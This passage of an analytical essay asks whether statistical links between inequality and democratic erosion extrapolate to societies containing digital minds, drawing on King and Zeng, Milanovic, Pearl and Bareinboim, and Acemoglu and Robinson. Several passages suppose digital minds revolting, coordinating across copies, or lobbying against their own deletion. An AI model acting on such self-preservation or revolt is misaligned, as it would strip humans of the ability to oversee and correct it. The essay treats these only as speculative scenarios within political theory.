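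The result is also hard to interpret. If a democracy spent 85% of its time in spells of erosion, each lasting the usual nine years, the breaks between them would last only about a year and a half, and probably no one would still call it a democracy.

### Other curves through the same countries

The table compares the equation with three alternatives. Two are straight lines, each drawn through two of Rau and Stokes's predictions. The third is an S-shaped curve like theirs, but it levels off at 50% instead of 100%.

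| Curve | Sweden (26.4) | United States (38.4) | South Africa (about 62) | Gini of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rau and Stokes's equation | 4% | 8.4% | 31% | 85% |
| Line through Sweden and the United States | 4% | 8.4% | 17% | 31% |
| Line through the United States and South Africa | −3% | 8.4% | 31% | 67% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 50% | 4% | 9.6% | 31% | 49% |

The straight lines fit the data less well than the equation does. One line roughly halves the risk for the most unequal countries, and the other gives countries with a Gini below 30 an impossible negative risk. Rau and Stokes had good reason to prefer a logit model, because its predictions always stay between 0 and 100%.

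The curve with a ceiling is a more serious rival to Rau and Stokes's equation. Its formula is 0.5 ÷ (1 + exp(4.612 − 0.0827 × Gini)), and between the Gini levels of Sweden and South Africa the two never differ by more than about two percentage points. With only 23 spells of erosion in the data, it would be hard to distinguish them. The 50% ceiling is invented for this example, but it would be correct if half of all democracies had courts and parties strong enough to withstand any amount of inequality. Rau and Stokes have published their data, so a researcher could check which curve fits slightly better up to a Gini of 62, but that would not show which is right at 99.

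Even if the equation has the right shape, its slope is uncertain. The estimate is 0.067, with a 95% range from about 0.034 to 0.100. If we hold the risk fixed at 7.4% for a Gini of 36, near the middle of the data, the lower slope gives a risk of 40% at a Gini of 99 and the higher slope gives 98%. A full calculation would also allow for uncertainty about the risk at 36. The range from 40% to 98% assumes that the logit model is correct. A different model could give a risk outside it, as the first straight line does at 31%.

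### Why the disagreement can grow with distance

The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved a general result about this problem. They were studying model dependence, which is how much an answer changes between statistical models that fit the observed data about equally well. Take two such models and a point in the middle of the data where they give nearly the same prediction. Assume that neither curve is ever steeper than some limit, and call the limits L1 and L2. To compare the models' predictions at a distant point, we can take a detour through the middle of the data:

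1. Follow the first model from the distant point back to the middle. Its prediction changes by at most L1 times the distance.
2. Switch to the second model. The prediction barely changes, because the models agree there.
3. Follow the second model out to the distant point. Its prediction changes by at most L2 times the distance.

The direct difference between the two predictions cannot be larger than all the changes along the detour added together. Therefore:

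largest possible disagreement ≈ (L1 + L2) × distance from the data

We can apply this to Rau and Stokes's equation and the line through the United States and South Africa. The equation's curve never rises by more than about 1.7 percentage points per Gini point, and the line rises by about 1.0. The two agree at South Africa's Gini. Two Gini points above that, they can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and ten points above it, by at most 26. At a Gini of 99, the limit is about 99 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100.

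The formula gives only the maximum difference between the models. At a Gini of 99, these two actually differ by about 17 percentage points. But a researcher who has only the data up to South Africa doesn't know how steep the true curve becomes after that. King and Zeng's assumption also rules out sudden jumps. If democracies collapsed abruptly above some level of inequality, even a distance of one point could matter a great deal.

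The usual statistical safeguards don't detect the problem. Confidence intervals widen as we move away from the data, but they are calculated on the assumption that the model's shape is correct. King and Zeng give the example of a model in which each year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, which implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. Searching for a better-fitting model doesn't help either, because there are no observations that far out to fit.

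Rau and Stokes's equation with income and the calendar year shows how quickly extrapolation can go wrong. It adds 0.180 to the logarithm of the odds of erosion each year. This describes 1995 to 2020 reasonably well, but over another 30 years it would multiply the odds by about 220. A democracy with a 5% risk in 2020 would have a 92% risk in 2050, even if its inequality and income stayed the same. Rau and Stokes make no such forecast, and nobody should use their equation to make one.

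### A test for extrapolation

King and Zeng also offer a way to check whether a question lies outside the data. With one variable, any value below the lowest observation or above the highest requires extrapolation. With two variables, we can draw each observation as a dot on paper and stretch a rubber band around the dots. The area inside the band is called the convex hull, and any point outside it requires extrapolation. The same idea extends to any number of variables.

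Calculating the hull for many variables would take a computer far too long. King and Zeng avoid this by checking whether a point is a weighted average of the observed points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If it is, the point lies inside the hull. A computer can do this check in seconds.

A point inside the hull can still have no data near it, so they also measure distance. For each variable, they divide the difference between two points by that variable's range, and then average the results. They count how many observations lie within a certain distance of the point, set at roughly the average distance between pairs of points in the dataset.

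To demonstrate both tools, King and Zeng took data on 5,814 country-years and asked what would have happened if each dictatorship had been a full democracy and each full democracy a dictatorship. A democratic Hungary in 1989 and a Polish dictatorship in 1990 were inside the hull, and about a quarter of the data lay close to the Hungarian case. A democratic Saudi Arabia and a Canadian dictatorship, both in 1996, were outside, because no country with the other form of government resembled them closely enough. Only 28% of the imagined cases were inside the hull, including 53% of the democracies turned into dictatorships and 18% of the dictatorships turned into democracies. They concluded that much of the research on the effects of democracy depends more on the choice of model than researchers realise.

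A Gini of 99 fails the test on inequality alone, but a society in which a tenth of the members were digital would fail it even with the same Gini as the United States. The digital share of the population is zero in every country-year that Rau and Stokes observed, and any weighted average of zeros is zero, so any society with digital minds would be outside the hull.

The test would detect this only if the researcher included the digital share of the population as a variable. King and Zeng say that their results depend on the researcher's choice of variables. A researcher who left out the digital share would be assuming that the presence of digital minds affects politics only through the Gini.

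### Are these tests too strict?

Several political scientists have criticised the tests. Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, objected that the hull excludes too much. They preferred to ask whether a value could occur in the population the data came from, even if nobody has observed it.

King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009) with an example. Suppose a variable takes only the values 0, 1 and 3 in the data, and a researcher wants to predict what happens at 200. If we assume the values come from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, then 200 is possible because the distribution allows any whole number from zero up. By the critics' standard, as King and Zeng describe it, a prediction at 200 would be acceptable, even though the data contain no information about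 what happens there.

They also quote Mark Twain, who observed that the lower Mississippi was shortening by 1.3 miles a year. He concluded that a million years earlier the river must have been more than 1.3 million miles long and stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico "like a fishing rod".

Sambanis and Michaelides also showed that more points fall outside the hull as the number of variables grows. King and Zeng answered that the test should behave this way, because observations do get further apart. If we divide each of ten variables into ten groups, there are ten billion combinations, and a thousand observations leave nearly all of them empty. King and Zeng have a point, but a test that almost every question fails is of limited use for choosing between questions. That criticism concerns borderline cases with many variables, however, and a Gini of 99 is far outside the observed range on that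 variable alone.

In *Of dinosaurs and barbecue sauce*, Schrodt (2007) raised the separate problem that a few unusual observations can stretch the hull. King and Zeng (2007) replied in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* that researchers should deal with outliers before applying the test. Schrodt's objection makes extrapolation from Rau and Stokes's data look even riskier, because South Africa alone determines the upper end of the range. Without it, the distance to 99 would be longer.

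The most practical dispute was about United Nations peacekeeping. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis had reported in 2000 that the UN's most ambitious missions, which combine soldiers with civilian work such as rebuilding institutions, strongly improved the chances of peace after civil wars. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), King and Zeng checked whether the data could show how each war would have turned out if the UN had made the opposite decision, and found that these hypothetical cases were far from the observed ones. They then changed the model so that the effect of a UN mission could depend on how long the war had lasted. By their account, the new model fitted the data about as well as the original but gave very different predictions.

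Sambanis and Doyle answered that their original model fitted better. King and Zeng responded that Sambanis and Doyle had reported only the most favourable of fourteen measures of fit, and that most of the others did not support the claim. Whichever model is better, adding one term was enough to change the answer about real wars and missions, and a prediction about digital minds would be much further from the evidence.

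### How unequal a society can be

No country in Rau and Stokes's data comes close to a Gini of 99, and for most of history no society could have. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson explain why in *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011). They define an "inequality possibility frontier", the highest Gini that a society could sustain at its level of income while everyone still had enough to survive.

They imagine a society of 100 people who each need 10 units of income to live. If total income is 1,050, 99 people must receive at least 990, which leaves at most 60 for the one rich person. The 99 are 99% of the population and receive at least 94.3% of the income, so the Gini can be at most 99 − 94.3 = 4.7. If total income rises to 2,000, the same 990 units are only 49.5% of it, and the Gini can reach 49.5.

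For the general formula, let *a* be the average income divided by the subsistence income, and let *e* be the elite's fraction of the population. Everyone outside the elite receives 1/*a* of the average income. Subtracting their share of income from their share of the population gives:

highest possible Gini = 100 × (1 − e) × (a − 1) ÷ a

If the elite is tiny, (1 − *e*) is almost 1, and the limit is 100(*a* − 1)/*a*. The limit is 50 at twice the subsistence income and 90 at ten times.

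Milanovic and colleagues estimated inequality in 28 pre-industrial societies, mostly from social tables, which list the classes of a society with their sizes and average incomes. They set subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices, after adjusting for differences in the cost of living. These are some of their estimates, along with figures for two modern countries:

| Society | Average income as a multiple of subsistence | Highest possible Gini | Estimated Gini |
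|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 53 | 39 |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 44 | 25 |
| Chile, 1861 | 4.3 | 77 | 64 |
| England and Wales, 1801 | 6.7 | 85 | 52 |
| South Africa, 2000 | 14.7 | 93 | 57 |
| United States, 2000 | 77.7 | 99 | 40 |

The richest pre-industrial society in the sample, Holland in 1732, had an average income 6.8 times subsistence, so none of the 28 societies could have sustained a Gini much above 85. The highest estimate was Chile's 64. Four colonies, including India in 1750 and Mexico around 1790, reached or slightly exceeded their own limits. Milanovic and colleagues suggest the estimates may be wrong or that some people lived below subsistence, which they could not do for long.

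A society can sustain a Gini of 99 only if its average income is at least 100 times subsistence. The United States was close to that level in 2000, yet its Gini was only about 40. Wealth therefore allows extreme inequality but doesn't guarantee it. The low Ginis of rich democracies today must have other causes, such as taxes, schooling or the demand for skilled workers, and those could change if digital minds did most of the work.

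Shulman and Bostrom consider a division in which humans have 0.01% of resources. If income were divided the same way, total income would have to be at least 10,000 times what all humans need to survive. Average world income in 2000 was about 20 times subsistence, so total income per human would have to be about 500 times higher than it was then, even if humans received only subsistence.

An extremely unequal society of this kind would also be extremely rich, so we have to extrapolate on income as well as inequality. Rau and Stokes's models give different results when we do. Suppose a society starts with the American risk of 8.4%, its Gini rises to 99, and its income per person becomes 100 times higher. The risk is then about 83% in the model with inequality and income, and about 37% in the model that also includes the calendar year, if we keep the year fixed. The results differ because national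 wealth has almost no effect in the first model but lowers the risk somewhat in the second. The estimate of that effect in the second model is only borderline significant, and no country in the data is anywhere near 100 times as rich as the United States.

Milanovic and colleagues also use the frontier to define another measure of inequality, the extraction ratio, which is a society's Gini divided by its highest possible Gini. It averaged 77% in the pre-industrial societies, compared with about 40% in the United States. They argue that the ratio may be a better guide to power and conflict than the Gini. Tanzania's Gini in 2000 was only about 35, but the country was so poor that this was not far below its highest possible Gini. *The Inequality Possibility Frontier* (2013), a World Bank working paper, reports that civil conflicts are longer and deadlier where the extraction ratio is higher.

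On this scale, the digital case falls within the historical range. A very rich society with a Gini of 99 would have an extraction ratio of about 99%, and the ratio was about 100% in Kenya in 1927 and North Africa in 1880. But both were under colonial rule, so they had no democracy to erode.

### Can theory supply the missing part of the curve?

A good theory can justify a prediction far from any observation. In the same exchange with King and Zeng, the political scientist James Morrow recalled a college friend who wondered what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. No one had observed such a world, but the theory of relativity provided an answer. King and Zeng agreed that theory can help, but added that few theories in political science lead to a specific equation.

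Theories of inequality and democracy differ on how the danger to an existing democracy changes as inequality grows. The tax argument implies that the danger keeps rising, while the property argument implies that it could barely change. Acemoglu and Robinson's inverted U, in which democracy is most likely to emerge at intermediate inequality, describes how dictatorships become democracies, so it doesn't imply that the danger to an existing democracy falls at extreme inequality. Boix's model has no peak at intermediate inequality.

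To extend the tax argument, suppose that everyone pays 30% of their income in tax and the government divides the revenue equally. If the richest 10% receive half of all income, the Gini is 40. They pay 15% of national income in tax and get 3% back, so they lose 12% of national income, or 24% of their own. Now suppose that the richest 1% receive practically everything, so that the Gini is 99. They lose 29.7% of their income. As the Gini rises from 40 to 99, then, the share of income that democracy costs each rich person rises only from 24% to 29.7%, while Rau and Stokes's equation multiplies the odds of erosion by about 52.

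If the elite's resistance depended only on this fraction, the danger would level off long before 99, much as it does in the curve with a ceiling. But voters might choose a higher tax rate when there was so much to gain, and a richer elite could afford more soldiers and lobbyists. Rau and Stokes's explanation relies on voters' resentment and has no formula. Resentment could keep growing as the gap widened, or it could fade if the poorer group lived very comfortably.

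There might also be a threshold above which inequality suddenly becomes dangerous. *Does inequality undermine democracy?* tested a few thresholds at a reader's suggestion. Some results linked inequality to weaker democracy once the richest 1% received more than 15% or 20% of all income. The link was no longer statistically significant when inequality was measured some years before democracy to reduce the problem of reverse causation. These tests were informal, and trying several thresholds in many models makes it likely that one will appear to work by chance. The data also stop at a Gini of 62, so they could not reveal a threshold at 80.

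King and Zeng list five options for researchers whose question is too far from the data. Such researchers can report how much the answer depends on the model, collect observations closer to the question, develop a theory that selects one model, test other predictions of the theory where data exist, or ask a question closer to the evidence. There are no closer observations of digital minds to collect, and no current theory is precise enough to select a model.

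The models apply more directly to one possible gap, in which a few humans own the digital minds and collect their earnings. As long as digital minds are property and not members of society, the population is still human and the Gini has its usual meaning. If the owners' profits raised a country's Gini from the American level to the South African one, Rau and Stokes's equation would put the yearly risk of erosion at 31% instead of 8.4%. That estimate still rests on a correlation, but it does not require guessing the shape of the curve beyond a Gini of 62.

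## Would the causes at work among humans also work between humans and digital minds?

Inequality might have different effects in a society with some digital members, even if its Gini were no higher than that of the United States. Applying findings about countries to such a society assumes that the gap between humans and digital minds would be inequality "of the same sort", which partly means that the same causes would be at work. For instance, if inequality endangers human democracies by making voters resentful, the finding applies only if a gap between humans and digital minds would also make voters resentful.

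### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they feed a chemical to rats to find out whether it is dangerous to humans. They need to know that the chemical acts the same way in both species, but if they knew how it acts in humans, they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, a book that Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. It doesn't help to assume that two populations are alike until someone finds a difference because, as Trott points out, we would then be most willing to extrapolate when we knew least.

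Steel proposes comparing only the few steps of the process where the species are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers found that mice detoxify them very effectively in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rats. Rats were therefore a better guide to humans than mice, and the researchers did not have to trace the whole process in people or deliberately expose anyone to the poison.

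*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains why this method helps less with predictions. People who had eaten aflatoxins already had higher rates of liver cancer. Many of them also had hepatitis B, so researchers only had to find out whether aflatoxins were to blame. A government that plans to hand out free mosquito nets has to predict how people will use them. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. Where nobody has ever handed out nets, there are no data on what people do with them. There are also no data on democracies shared with digital minds, because none has existed.

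Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do with the nets, although they may not know or may have reasons to mislead. We could likewise ask voters whether they would resent rich digital minds. We would learn less from asking today's AI systems whether they feel envy, because they learned to write from human texts, which are full of envy, and a developer could train the next system to answer differently.

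### Marking what may differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out mathematically when researchers can carry a causal effect from one population to another. They call this transportability. In their main example, researchers have tested a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict how well it would work in New York, where people are older. Suppose that it cures 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones, and that 70% of people in Los Angeles are young but only 40% in New York. The treatment then cures 16% of patients in Los Angeles. For New York, we keep the effect at each age and change the weights:

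0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

This is correct only if New Yorkers respond to the treatment the same way as people their age in Los Angeles. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a diagram. Arrows run from age to treatment (because older people seek treatment more often), from age to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. A small square points to each variable that may be determined differently in the two cities. Here a square points to age but not to recovery, and the missing square at recovery represents the assumption that makes the calculation possible.

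We can draw a similar diagram for Rau and Stokes's account of democratic erosion:

inequality → resentment → votes for a leader who attacks the courts → erosion

To apply this chain of causes to a society with digital minds, we need a square at each step that might work differently there. Inequality needs one because it would have different sources, resentment because people might not compare themselves with machines, votes because digital minds might vote differently from humans, and erosion because the courts might depend on computers that someone else controls. With a square at every step, we can't infer anything about that society from the human data. We can remove a square only by giving a reason to think that the step works the same way in both societies, and Pearl and Bareinboim say that their method presupposes such knowledge. Their method also starts from a causal effect that an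 experiment has established, whereas Rau and Stokes found a correlation.

Another of their examples shows how an accurate measure can still mislead. Suppose the researchers recorded how well people speak the language instead of their age. Language skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it tends to rise with age. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier, a New Yorker with a given score is younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same score, and so responds differently. The Gini coefficient may be a similar proxy. Among humans, high inequality tends to accompany insecure work and poor schools. If these are what damage democracy, a high Gini caused only by very rich digital minds might do little harm, while democracy could be badly harmed even with a Gini close to zero if digital minds had taken most of the jobs that humans used to do.

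Khosrowi adds that the same factor can have opposite effects in two populations. Extra lessons may help pupils in one school by letting them review the material. In another school, classmates may look down on pupils who need extra lessons, so those pupils lose confidence and do worse. Adjusting for how many pupils get extra lessons would make the prediction worse if we assumed that the lessons helped everywhere.

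### When the predictors changed among humans

Political scientists have already seen good predictors fail even though all the citizens were still human. When military coups were the main threat, old and wealthy democracies were the safest. Rau and Stokes found no sign that a democracy's age protects it from erosion, and they found that national wealth gave weak protection, only in some models. In one of those models, raising a typical country's inequality from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile increased the risk of erosion more than twice as much as lowering its income from the middle to the 25th percentile.

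By Rau and Stokes's count, democracy in the United States began to erode in 2016. Someone who relied on the older research in 1995 would have called the country one of the safest democracies in the world, because it was the oldest and one of the richest.

The reason may be that age and wealth had protected democracies against one method of attack, the coup. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, reason that a coup disrupts the economy, so the elite loses less by attempting one in a recession, when incomes are already low. They suggest that rich countries may have kept their democracies partly because their economies were more stable. An elected leader who replaces judges one at a time does not have to disrupt the economy, so economic stability would offer little protection. If this explanation is right, researchers could not have predicted from the correlation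 alone that wealth would do less against erosion, but they could have if they had understood why wealth prevented coups.

Inequality, by contrast, had mixed results in studies of the coup era, but Rau and Stokes found it to be one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion. So a finding can also become stronger in a new setting. In this case the threat changed from coups to erosion, but the citizens were still human. With digital minds, both the threat and the citizens could change at once.

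### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites share power because citizens can threaten them. In his lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2024) reduces the threat to two numbers. One is the share of all income that goes to the rich (θ), and the other is the share of the economy that a revolt would permanently destroy (μ). In this model a revolt always succeeds, and the poor divide whatever is left.

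1. Without a revolt or any redistribution, the poor receive 1 − θ of the economy's income.
2. After a revolt, they receive 1 − μ.
3. They gain if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which means that θ must be larger than μ.

The number of poor individuals cancels out of this condition because the same individuals share the income before and after the revolt. So, unlike the Gini, the condition does not depend on how we count digital minds.

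| Share of the rich (θ) | Share destroyed (μ) | Poor group's income before | Poor group's income after | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.01% | 0% | No |

The incomes are percentages of the economy before the revolt. As θ rises from 0.6 to 0.9999, the possible gain becomes enormous, but the threat of revolt still disappears if a revolt would destroy everything (μ = 1). In Acemoglu's model, μ = 1 also represents times when citizens cannot organise. The poor then never revolt, and an elite in power pays no tax. A larger gap therefore need not lead to more conflict, and a society with an extreme gap may be peaceful because the weaker side has no leverage.

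If digital minds were the rich group, whether humans could gain from a revolt would depend heavily on how the digital minds had become rich. Suppose they received 99.99% of all income because they did 99.99% of the work, and that they would stop working after a revolt. The revolt would then destroy at least 99.99% of the economy, so the share destroyed (μ) would be at least as large as the digital minds' share of income (θ), and humans could not gain. But if digital minds were rich because they owned power stations and automated factories that would run just as well for humans, μ could be small and humans could be strongly tempted to revolt.

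The model also overstates how much risk comfortable people would take, because it counts only income and treats every additional dollar as equally valuable. In the middle row of the table, a successful revolt makes the poor 5,000 times richer. Even if a failed revolt left them with nothing, the poor in the model would revolt whenever their chance of success was better than 1 in 5,000. Humans who lived well on 0.01% of a very large economy would probably not revolt at those odds.

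A revolt by poor digital minds might be more dangerous than one by poor humans. Digital workers who already ran the machines could take them over with little damage. If a revolt destroyed only 5% of income (μ = 0.05), digital minds would gain from revolting as soon as humans took more than 5% of all income. Digital minds might also find it easier to act together. Knutsen mentions the common criticism that these theories assume ordinary people can organise a revolt even though each would prefer to let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model avoids this problem by giving the poor who revolt a private reward. The assumption could be more realistic for copies of a digital mind than for peasants or factory workers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a mind whose goals make no reference to itself can be copied into a whole population that wants the same thing, and that some such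 groups might be willing to sacrifice individual members.

However, the owners of digital minds would have means of control that no landlord ever had. They could inspect a mind's motives, test a copy to see what would provoke it, or switch it off. They could also build minds content to serve, which would not revolt however large θ became.

The outlook is worst for ordinary humans in a society where a few people own the digital minds. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the threats citizens can make against elites include strikes, demonstrations, riots and revolution. A strike hurts owners because they lose what the workers would have produced, but they lose no output if digital minds do the work.

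Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott. After an irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to harvest rice twice a year, landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, so they began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring villagers. Rich farmers had previously given feasts and bonuses, and had been lenient with tenants after a bad harvest, partly to make sure they would have workers when they needed them. Once they had machines, these customs declined along with wages. Digital workers could have the same effect on a whole country, and digital police could make that effect worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better technology for coordination could make despots harder to overthrow and give them less reason to consider what the public wants.

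A credible threat doesn't always lead to democracy either. The elite can try to buy citizens off for as long as the threat lasts. In Acemoglu's model, citizens accept this only if they expect to have fairly frequent chances to threaten the elite again, because otherwise the payments will soon stop for good. If such chances are rare, they hold out for the vote, which lasts longer. Humans who expect to lose their economic importance to digital minds would be in the same position as citizens whose chances are rare. By the same reasoning, they should use their present leverage to secure rights that would outlast it.

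Acemoglu and Robinson's main explanation of why elites grant democracy depends on the fact that human rulers can break their promises. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement permanently. An owner of digital minds could then promise the public a fixed income for ever, and people could believe the promise without having any votes, so Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation would no longer apply. The same technology could enforce a democratic constitution or a tyranny.

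Most of this theory concerns how citizens first win democracy. The same leverage plausibly helps them keep it, but this goes beyond the 2000 model, in which the poor cannot revolt immediately after a coup.

### Who would the median voter be?

The tax argument needs a poor majority. In a two-group model, whichever group is larger contains the median voter, the one in the middle when we rank voters by the tax rate they prefer. Acemoglu assumes that more than half of the population is poor, that everyone pays the same rate, and that everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. Taxes also waste some income. If the wasted share equals half the square of the tax rate, his formula for the rate a poor voter prefers becomes:

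preferred tax rate = (θ − δ) ÷ (1 − δ)

In this median-voter model, if the richest tenth of the population receives 60% of all income, the median voter wants a tax of about 56%. If there are 8 billion humans and 1 billion digital minds, and the digital minds receive 99.99% of income, the median voter is a human who wants a tax of almost 100%. But if the digital minds can vote and copy themselves until there are more than 8 billion of them, the median voter becomes a digital mind and the preferred tax falls to zero, even though the two groups' shares of income haven't changed.

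The result changes again if digital minds become so numerous that each is poorer than a human. With 800 trillion of them sharing the same 99.99%, the average human has about ten times as much as the average digital mind. If an electorate of digital minds voted to equalise incomes, humans would lose 90% of theirs, while each digital mind would gain less than 0.01%. According to the tax argument, digital voters would have only a tiny motive to do this, but humans could not outvote them.

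All this assumes that voters vote in their own financial interest, but someone who can manufacture voters can also choose what they will vote for. If 100 million people split 52 to 48, adding slightly more than 4 million voters to the losing side reverses the result. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either restrict their production or give up the rule of one person, one vote. If it did neither, the median voter's income would explain little, because the outcome would depend on who made the most voters.

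If only humans could vote, the tax argument would carry over much better. A relatively poor human majority would face a rich digital minority, much as the citizens face an elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's work. It is still uncertain how bitter the conflict would be. A 1% tax on all income, with the proceeds reserved for humans, would make humans about a hundred times richer and cost the digital minds 1% of their income. If voters wanted a comfortable life, that tax would be enough, and rich digital minds would hardly notice it. But the voters in Acemoglu's model keep raising the tax until the waste outweighs the gain.

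Digital wealth might also be able to leave the country. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to be less stable when the elite owns land and other assets that are easy to tax. According to *Political transition in a small open economy*, a study of South Africa, the growth of the finance sector in the later years of apartheid made democracy less threatening to the elite, because the elite's ability to move money abroad would discourage high taxes. A digital mind could move its software to another country in minutes. Data centres and power stations are more like land because they are hard to move, so their owners would have more to fear from voters. According to the same study, the threat of moving wealth abroad restrains voters only when inequality is low enough for them to accept less redistribution, so it might fail where inequality was greatest.

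If a few humans own the digital minds and the digital minds cannot vote, these complications about voters do not arise. The median voter is a human who owns no digital minds, so the tax argument applies as it does today.

### What would digital minds want to buy?

Knutsen notes that concentrated wealth can buy influence over legislators, judges and the media. We know roughly what wealthy humans want from that influence, such as lower taxes and lighter regulation. A digital mind might care more about cheap electricity, permission to copy itself, or a law against deleting or altering it. Humans would compete with it for electricity but might lose very little by protecting it from deletion. A digital mind that cared only about mathematics or about looking after one family might have no interest in politics.

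Still, almost any goal requires computing power, and a hostile law could take that away. Even a digital mind with modest aims would have a reason to lobby, if only in self-defence. It might also lobby more effectively than rich people can. Bostrom and Shulman list campaign finance laws among the institutions that assume people are bad at coordinating. If each donor may give $1,000, a million copies with the same goal could legally give $1 billion to one candidate, while a million human donors would usually disagree about whom to support.

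Digital minds too poor to buy influence could still increase their owners' influence. They could write to legislators, answer every critic and run campaigns in all districts at once for the price of their electricity. A rich human owner would then need less money to have the same political effect.

This mechanism carries over most easily to a society in which a few humans own the digital minds. The buyers would be people who want what rich people already want, so we would not need to know what digital minds want, or whether they want anything. The remaining doubts are about the human evidence, including Ansell and Samuels's argument that rich people have little reason to undermine an established democracy.

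### Would anyone feel envy?

People tend to compare themselves with those they consider their equals, so a colleague's pay rise can hurt more than a monarch's wealth. Humans might not see digital minds as equals, and so might not envy rich ones, especially if human living standards were rising quickly.

But Rau and Stokes's account does not require people to envy their equals. In very unequal countries, they write, leaders direct the grievances of people who feel left behind at economic and social elites, and sometimes at migrants or at ethnic and religious minorities. Digital minds could be targets both as elites, since they might be extremely rich, and as outsiders, since they would certainly be unfamiliar. People who had lost their jobs to digital minds would have a grievance whether or not they felt envy. A politician could tell those voters that the courts were protecting machines from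 humans, and that little would be lost by bringing such courts under control.

The gap could also contribute to polarization. Parties might divide over whether digital minds should own property or vote, and supporters could come to see opponents as defenders of slavery, while opponents see them as a threat to humanity. That would resemble the mechanism among humans, but because the dispute would be about legal status, it could be just as bitter if digital minds were poor.

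Resentment might lead to less inequality. Rau and Stokes observe that incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, even as both men eroded democracy. A leader who taxed digital minds heavily and shared out the money could likewise narrow the gap between humans and digital minds, giving voters much of what they had asked for, while taking over the courts.

Whether poor digital minds would resent rich humans depends largely on who made them and why. Emulations of human brains would presumably be as capable of envy as the people they came from. A company that sold lifelike companions might give them a wish for independence because customers found it more convincing, while one that sold digital office workers would have good reason not to. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they warn that consent is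 a poor safeguard when someone has engineered it. A society could therefore contain a huge class of badly treated digital minds without any of the resentment that such treatment would produce in humans. Its democracy might be stable, but that stability would not be evidence that it was just.

### Would rich digital minds demand rights?

Ansell and Samuels expect newly rich groups to demand political rights to protect their wealth from rulers who could seize it. Digital minds might have stronger reasons than industrialists to want this protection, because a digital mind that loses its hardware may not survive. Bostrom and Shulman add that the copies of one mind might all live off the intellectual property they embody, so a single theft could ruin them all.

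Speed would also make rich digital minds value stability. Suppose governments confiscated property once every 50 years, and digital minds lived through events a thousand times faster than humans. If political change sped up to match, a confiscation would occur about every 18 days. Bostrom and Shulman argue that humans could not expect to live out a normal lifespan safely amid so many upheavals, and that they would need extremely stable peace and economic protections to be secure. Humans and rich digital minds would then both want reliable courts, which is the most hopeful version of the property argument.

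However, courts can be reliable without democracy. Rich digital minds might get the same protection from a dictator whose promises a machine enforced, or from a territory of their own. The threat would also come from a different group. The industrialists in Ansell and Samuels's account feared a landed elite that ruled without elections. In a society where humans already vote, rich digital minds would have to fear the voters, like the elite in the tax argument. They would have good reason to demand votes for themselves, but the property argument gives them no reason to defend the votes of humans.

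How the argument applies to humans who own digital minds depends on what the law counts as property. As long as courts enforce their ownership, the owners have little reason to attack a system that serves them well. If voters came to believe that digital minds should be free, a majority could eliminate most of the owners' wealth with one law. The owners would then have as strong a motive to resist democracy as any elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

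## What do other large gaps between unlike parties show?

The rich and poor citizens in Rau and Stokes's data own very different amounts, but they can understand, help and hurt one another in much the same ways. Humans and digital minds might differ in those abilities too. Relationships between less similar parties, such as humans and animals, may therefore be closer comparisons, though they provide no statistical estimates.

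### Creatures too weak to resist

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not be bound by justice towards them, and that they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

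Hume argued that rules of justice owe their whole authority to their usefulness. People favor themselves and have to work for most of what they want, so they all gain if everyone leaves other people's property alone. On this view, humans would gain nothing by extending the rule to creatures who could not harm them. Hume also thought property would be pointless if everything were as plentiful as air. Even a very rich digital economy might never reach that point, because new copies of digital minds would keep needing more computing power.

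Digital minds would be in the position of Hume's creatures if their owners could pause or delete them at will, and humans would be if digital minds ran the power stations and the police. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that the creatures can obey orders and resent their inferior status, but they neither help make the conventions of justice nor benefit from them. If Hume is right, the weaker side's rights depend on its ability to make the stronger side worse off, as they do in Acemoglu's model of revolt.

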